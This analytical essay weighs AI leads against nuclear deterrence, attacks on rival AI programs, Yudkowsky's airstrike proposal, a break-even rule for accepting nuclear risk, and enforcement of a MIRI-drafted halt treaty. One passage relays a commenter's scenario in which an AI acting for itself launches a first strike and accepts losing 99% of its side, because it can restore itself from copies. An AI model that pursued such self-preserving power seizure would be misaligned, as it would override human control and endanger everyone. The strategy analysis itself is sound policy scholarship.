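A lead measured in months doesn't show how much of China's AI capability depends on the United States. *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. China couldn't train on the outputs of a secret military model, so the gap in military AI might become wider than the gap between public models.

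A month of lead may also represent more AI progress than it used to. Lifland and colleagues report METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. If both countries moved at that speed, a seven-month lead would contain as much progress as a 14-month lead once did. The leader could design better systems but would still have only seven months to build them before its rival had equally good AI.

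The defender would have to keep developing new countermeasures, and Pimpale expects the leader to overcome them faster than the defender can invent more. The defender stays safe only if each countermeasure lasts longer than the next one takes to prepare. Suppose each set of decoys works for 18 months and its replacement takes 12 months to build. If better AI let the leader see through each set in nine months, the defender would be exposed for three months before each replacement was ready.

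### The dangerous interval

Before the leader can disarm its rival, there may be a period when the rival can still retaliate but expects to lose that ability. In the visible build-up, this period lasts from month 12, when the rival notices the danger, until month 30, when it has adapted. In the faster build-up, the rival has only six months between noticing the danger and losing its deterrent.

A defender in this position might enlarge its arsenal or raise its alert level. Goldstein and Salib also describe more extreme possibilities, such as a system that fires the whole arsenal automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals. A desperate state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, since enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter. Missile defenses would be useless against this threat because it requires no missiles. Most of these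 measures would also make an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war more likely.

Horowitz (2026) expects states to be more likely to use AI in dangerous ways when they lack confidence in their second-strike forces. An AI lead could therefore push the weaker side to hand more of its nuclear decisions to AI systems that are worse than the leader's.

The defender could also attack first, by striking the leader's satellites or chip supply, or by sabotaging its AI program, as Delaney describes in setting out the case for MAIM. Pimpale thinks attacks on the AI program would work only early on, before the leader has trained the AIs it needs. This gives the defender a reason to attack early, while its evidence is still poor.

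Using nuclear weapons is the most extreme way to act first. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel it has to strike if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. Fearon considers a premeditated first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first.

An AI leader could make a rival doubt its ability to retaliate even without being able to disarm it. The Arms Control Association cites a warning from John Shanahan, a retired American general, that AI able to reliably locate missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The leader may also improve its software in secret, so the absence of new factories can't reassure the rival much.

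Sarah Kreps thinks a long period of ambiguity before AGI is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages countries and companies to cut corners. Both could be partly right. If each month of the ambiguous period carried a 0.5% risk of war, the total risk over 18 months would be about 9%. Shortening the period to six months would reduce the total to about 3% if the monthly risk stayed the same. But if rushing raised the monthly risk to 2%, the total over six months would be about 11%.

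A treaty limiting interceptors, surveillance satellites or the computing used for military research could give the defender more time to adapt. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign, because only the weaker side would gain. That seems too pessimistic, since the leader is also in danger throughout the interval and might accept limits to avoid that danger. But the two sides would have to agree before the leader believed the interval was nearly over.

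### Disabling chips and disabling arsenals

An attacker needs a much smaller AI lead to disable an AI program than to disarm a nuclear state. Ukraine used drones to put several Russian data centers out of action with little or no AI lead. Shutting down a superpower's entire AI program for years would be far harder, but the attacker would still benefit from partial success and could try again.

A country that lost 90% of its AI computing to an attack would probably drop out of the AI race for some time. But if China lost 90% of its nuclear warheads, it could still destroy many American cities with the rest.

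A state is therefore likely to be able to disable a rival's AI program before it can disarm the rival. If, in the earlier example, AI enabled a state to disable its rival's chips in month 6 and to disarm the rival in month 42 at the earliest, the state would spend at least three years able to attack the AI program but unable to prevent nuclear retaliation.

If the leader waited until it could both disarm its rival and stop the rival's AI program, it would probably defeat the purpose of attacking. Pimpale's shortest breakout time, 24 months, is nearly three times the longest recent estimate of the American lead. A rival nine months behind would match the AI the leader had at the start of those 24 months long before the leader could disarm it. If AI at that level was already dangerous enough to justify an attack, disarming would come too late. The leader could gain time by stopping the rival's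 AI program first, but it would then risk the retaliation that disarming was meant to prevent.

The lead required also depends on how much damage the attacker will accept. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that an AI acting for itself might tolerate losing 99% of its side, because it could restore itself from surviving copies. The author agrees that such an actor could strike with a much smaller lead, but expects a democratic United States to attack only if it were nearly certain of avoiding a catastrophic response.

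An actor that could disarm its rivals might not need to attack them. Its lead would have to be so long that no rival was close behind, so it would not have the usual reason to act quickly. It could also rely on the threat alone. Pimpale suggests that a state might reveal its new forces, and that a rival with no hope of retaliating might give in without fighting. The leader could then demand inspections or a halt to AI development.

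That would work only if the rival believed the threat. The leader couldn't prove its claim with a full test, and the more it revealed about how the strike would work, the more it would help the rival prevent it.

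## How much nuclear risk could stopping an AI program justify?

An attacker that can't disarm its opponent has to decide how much risk of nuclear retaliation to accept. That depends on how much the attack would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe, how bad that catastrophe would be compared with a nuclear war, and what else the attacker could do. A small nuclear risk might be worth accepting for a lasting halt, but an attack that only delays the program by a few months justifies much less risk.

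### The TIME article

In a March 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky openly accepted some nuclear risk to stop AI development. He was responding to an open letter that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought this was far too little, because he expects a superhuman AI built under anything like present conditions to kill everyone.

He proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and lower the legal limit on training as methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted them to say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear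 exchange.

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* took this as a call to threaten other countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in a note dated March 31. The members would accept a risk of nuclear retaliation by the target but would not use nuclear weapons first, and he still supports the taboo against first use.

In the note, Yudkowsky also explains why the members should announce their policy in advance. Suppose Britain, the United States and China believed that large training runs could kill everyone, and Russia began building a cluster and promised nuclear retaliation for any attack on it. Yudkowsky thinks the three countries would attack anyway. Russia would need to know this beforehand, even if the fear of AI were mistaken, because otherwise it might expect them to back down.

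### An announced rule and a surprise attack

In this example, Russia could avoid the attack by not building the cluster, a choice that the victim of a surprise pivotal act doesn't have. The members would also have stopped their own large training runs, which should make Russia less afraid of being dominated.

But an announcement, like any warning, gives Russia time to prepare and to repeat its nuclear threat until withdrawing it would be humiliating. Clear warnings help prevent wars that start because one side misjudges the other, but they help much less when both sides intend to do what they say.

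Yudkowsky concedes that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, and that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary. He cites as a precedent Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor, and thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The bombing is a weak precedent for attacking a nuclear power because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The UN Security Council also unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq went on to build a larger secret program.

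Many critics object mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence that AI will be catastrophic. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the article on the forum LessWrong, thinks most people would call the proposals deranged if the risk were about 1% and would support drastic action if it were above 50%. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* thinks a risk of 20%, or even 50%, calls for a very different strategy than Yudkowsky's level of confidence does.

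Many published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe fall between 1% and 50%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects several. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% chance in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given 10% to 25%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

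### The break-even rule

On a simple comparison of expected harms, an attack is worth its nuclear risk only if

n < k × (a₀ − a₁)

where:

- n is the chance of nuclear war that the attack adds
- a₀ is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the attack
- a₁ is that chance with the attack
- k is how many times worse the AI catastrophe would be than the nuclear war.

An attack that cuts the chance of AI catastrophe from 20% to 15% can justify a nuclear risk of at most 5% if the two disasters are equally bad, or at most 50% if the AI catastrophe is ten times worse.

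The rule depends on how much an attack would reduce the danger from AI, so a high estimate of the total danger is not enough to justify one. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 50%, but expects an attack to reduce it only to 49%, should accept at most a 1% nuclear risk if the disasters are equally bad. The estimates that Scher and colleagues collect are all of the total danger, and nobody has a comparable set for how much an attack would reduce it.

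The rule also greatly simplifies by treating each disaster as a single event of known size. A nuclear war could mean one explosion over the sea or thousands over cities, and an AI catastrophe could leave survivors. *Today's AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford, warns that all-or-nothing comparisons between AI and nuclear war risk repeating a kind of thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

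Delaney also considers who would shape the future if everyone survived, which the rule leaves out. An American who strongly opposes sharing power with China would accept less nuclear risk to get a joint slowdown than one who doesn't mind sharing it.

### How many people would a nuclear war kill?

A nuclear war could immediately kill tens to hundreds of millions of people. In 2019, researchers at Princeton simulated a war between the United States and Russia and estimated that it would kill about 34 million people and injure 57 million within hours. That estimate excludes later deaths from fallout, hunger and the collapse of medical care.

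Hunger after a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions. Burning cities would put soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues modeled this in *Nature Food* in 2022, assuming that countries stop trading food. In their largest case, a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 weapons, about 360 million people die directly and more than 5 billion starve within two years. In their smallest case, India and Pakistan use 100 much smaller weapons, about 27 million people die directly, and roughly 255 million starve.

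Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to affect the climate. In 2018, a group at Los Alamos simulated a war with 100 small weapons and found little effect on the climate, because most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out. Alan Robock and other researchers who expect severe cooling replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation ended too soon. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the evidence in 2025 and found large uncertainties at every stage, from what would catch fire to how societies would cope. Rationing food and feeding people the crops that now go to livestock could save many lives.

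The value of k depends heavily on this dispute. About 8.3 billion people are alive today. An AI catastrophe that killed all of them would be about 1.6 times as deadly as a nuclear war that starved 5.3 billion, but about 23 times as deadly as one that killed 360 million. With the same five-point cut, the limit on nuclear risk would be about 8% if the war killed 5.3 billion people. If it killed 360 million, the limit would be above 100%, so the rule would allow an attack that was certain to start a nuclear war.

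Counting future generations raises k much further. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, because the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. With k in the thousands, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would justify almost any nuclear risk. Anyone who reasons this way should be very sure that the attack would cut the risk of extinction, since a mistaken attack could cause a nuclear war without doing so.

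### What a delay is worth

The example above assumed that the attack reduces the danger permanently. Attacks on data centers mostly delay AI development, which helps only if people use the time to make AI safer or to agree on a halt. Suppose there is a one in five chance that they do, and the risk of an AI catastrophe falls from 20% to 15% only if they do. The expected reduction is then one percentage point. The limit on nuclear risk falls from 5% to 1% if the two disasters are equally bad, and from 50% to 10% if the AI catastrophe is ten times worse.

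The time gained also depends on who is in second place. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. An attack that stopped only the leader would presumably gain about as little time, unless the attacker stopped its own program too. They think even a five-year pause might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe.

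A delay has some value even if nobody uses it well, because people live a little longer before any catastrophe. If the average person has about 40 years left, postponing a catastrophe by two years saves a twentieth of what those people would lose. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, this is worth about as much as cutting the risk by one percentage point. But a delay also postpones new medicines and AI's other benefits.

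The 5% limit applies to a whole campaign, so the earlier example of ten rounds of sabotage, with a total nuclear risk of about 18%, would be well above it.

### Racing carries nuclear risk too

Letting an AI program continue also carries nuclear risk, partly because AI could make nuclear forces easier to find. *Against racing to AGI* adds that large numbers of autonomous weapons, such as small drones, could do great damage without obviously crossing a nuclear red line, until the victim used force to stop them. Governments in a race would also have less time to calm a crisis or negotiate.

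The n in the break-even rule should therefore be the risk of nuclear war with an attack minus the risk without one. Suppose the risk would be 9% with an attack and 5% in a race without one. The attack would add four percentage points, which is just under the 5% limit in the original example. Someone who used the full 9% as n would reject the attack.

But racing isn't the only alternative, and an attack that is slightly better than a race may still be worse than something else.

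### Resilience

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy they call AGI Rideout, which draws on the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI, but it would not try to win the race or slow it. Its priority would be to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course progress takes, and to keep as many options open as possible.

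On the break-even measure, Rideout should mainly reduce the nuclear risk. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack before it happens, and rivals gain less by sabotaging an AI industry that can recover. But the strategy does little to directly address the risk of an AI escaping human control. Some of the military countermeasures, such as better missile defenses, could also worry rivals.

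### The case for cooperation

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts the case for racing to superintelligence should prefer an agreement. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, a government that is behind has good reason to attack the leader. A technology able to defeat every military would also be extremely dangerous if its owner lost control of it, and the few people who controlled it could overthrow their own government.

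They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same conclusion and illustrates it with payoffs. Each side gets 5 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. When a government thinks there is a probability q that its rival will hold back, holding back is better if

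5q > 3q + (1 − q)

which is true whenever q is above one third. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. They only have to make each side reasonably confident in the other.

This result depends on the order of the payoffs. If racing alone were worth 6 instead of 3, and the other payoffs stayed the same, racing would be better whatever the rival did. The race would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which RAND thinks is possible. Leaders who believe they can control a superintelligence and use it safely may well see the payoffs that way.

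### The options compared

The table compares the options by expected harm, in units where 100 is a nuclear war that is certain to happen. All the probabilities are invented.

| Option | AI catastrophe | Nuclear war | Expected harm if equally bad | Expected harm if AI is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 20% | 5% | 25 | 205 |
| Attack the rival's AI program | 15% | 9% | 24 | 159 |
| Resilience | 19% | 3% | 22 | 193 |
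| Try for an agreement, with a 30% chance of success | 16.4% | 4.4% | 21 | 168 |

The last row assumes that a successful agreement would lower the two risks to 8% and 3%, and that a failed attempt would leave the race as it was.

If nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are equally bad, attacking is worse than every option except racing, and trying for an agreement is better than attacking as long as its chance of success is above about 7%. If the AI catastrophe is ten times worse, attacking is the best option unless the chance of an agreement is above about 38%. The case for an attack is therefore strongest for someone who thinks that extinction is far worse than nuclear war and that diplomacy is nearly hopeless.

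The table leaves out the order of events. A government that tries to negotiate can still attack later, but an attack would probably rule out an agreement for years. That favors negotiating first unless very little time is left.

### What a verified halt would involve

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, together worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

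The draft also restricts research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. Without that restriction, ordinary computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous. The United States and China would each keep using their own spies to check on the other.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist yet. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI and the end of the American lead.

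### Enforcement against a nuclear-armed state

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists ways members could respond if a state tried to build superintelligence: trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council, followed in extreme cases by targeted cyber or military action. Members could use force only in an emergency or after trying everything else. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the damage to others and stop once the dangerous work stopped.

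These measures would work best against a nuclear-armed state with few chips. Members would refuse to sell it chips or the machines that make them, so Russia or North Korea would struggle to build a large cluster, and other countries would have time to respond. The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired them without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea, a former member, also acquired them. In 1994 the United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor but decided to negotiate, partly because it feared a conventional war.

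China or the United States would be the hardest violator to stop. Both have vetoes in the Security Council, and the agreement's executive council, which initially consists of just these two, requires unanimous consent. If one of them expelled the inspectors and resumed training, the other would have to act more or less alone. The violator would already have the chips, since the draft lets countries keep them for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories would force a violator to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they accept this risk because they want to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

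Instead of attacking, the other side could respond to a violation by threatening to restart its own program. In a trust dilemma this threat may be enough, because the violator would lose the halt it preferred. Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need airstrikes at all, since leaders who understood the danger of a race would not want to start one. That seems too optimistic, because a single leader who disagreed about the danger could break the agreement.

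Another possibility is to disable the violator's chips remotely. The draft allows for hardware that would let the executive council do this, but Scher and colleagues warn that current technology probably has security holes. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes giving every participating country significant means to halt dangerous AI anywhere. No single government could then protect a violator with its veto, but any member might be able to shut down a rival's computers for other reasons.

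An existing halt strengthens the case for force in one respect. In an open race, another developer is only a few months behind the one that is stopped. If everyone else has already stopped, the violator may account for most of the remaining danger. Suppose its project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and an attack would cut that to 5%. If a nuclear war would be as bad as the AI catastrophe, the limit on nuclear risk is 15%, three times the limit in the original example. The violator would also face a coalition instead of one rival. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition in which former enemies join against an urgent shared threat.

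### Who may take such a risk?

Even if the expected benefits of an attack outweighed the risks, it isn't obvious that a company or a single government would have the right to launch it. In the worst estimates of nuclear famine, many of the people who die are in countries that had nothing to do with AI or the war. They would have no say in the decision, and the attacker might be wrong about the danger from AI. This objection is broader than Critch's objection to AI developers planning pivotal acts, because it also applies to elected governments.

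The main reply is that developers racing to build superintelligence also put everyone at risk without their consent. Katzke and Futerman describe how a government could rationally do this. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control and threatening human survival, while holding back carries a 20% chance that China builds it and either loses control or dominates them. If they consider domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. Most people in other countries would presumably see the choice differently, since many would survive American or Chinese domination.

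This reply shows that racing also needs a justification, but it doesn't justify an attack. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that leaders owe special duties to their own citizens but must also prevent grave harm to people anywhere. Catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may consider, and the government should weigh national advantage only among the remaining strategies. Applied strictly, this would rule out both a reckless race and an attack likely to start a nuclear war. A government that thinks all its remaining options are catastrophically risky would get less guidance and would still have to compare the risks.

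Yudkowsky's answer relies on the difference between lawful and unlawful force. In a note from March 30, 2023, he compares enforcing a treaty to enforcing a law, which also ultimately depends on force. An agreement among most of the world's governments would have a much better claim to act for everyone than one company or one state would. But it would still impose its rule on countries that never signed, and the lawfulness of an attack would not make a resulting famine any less deadly.
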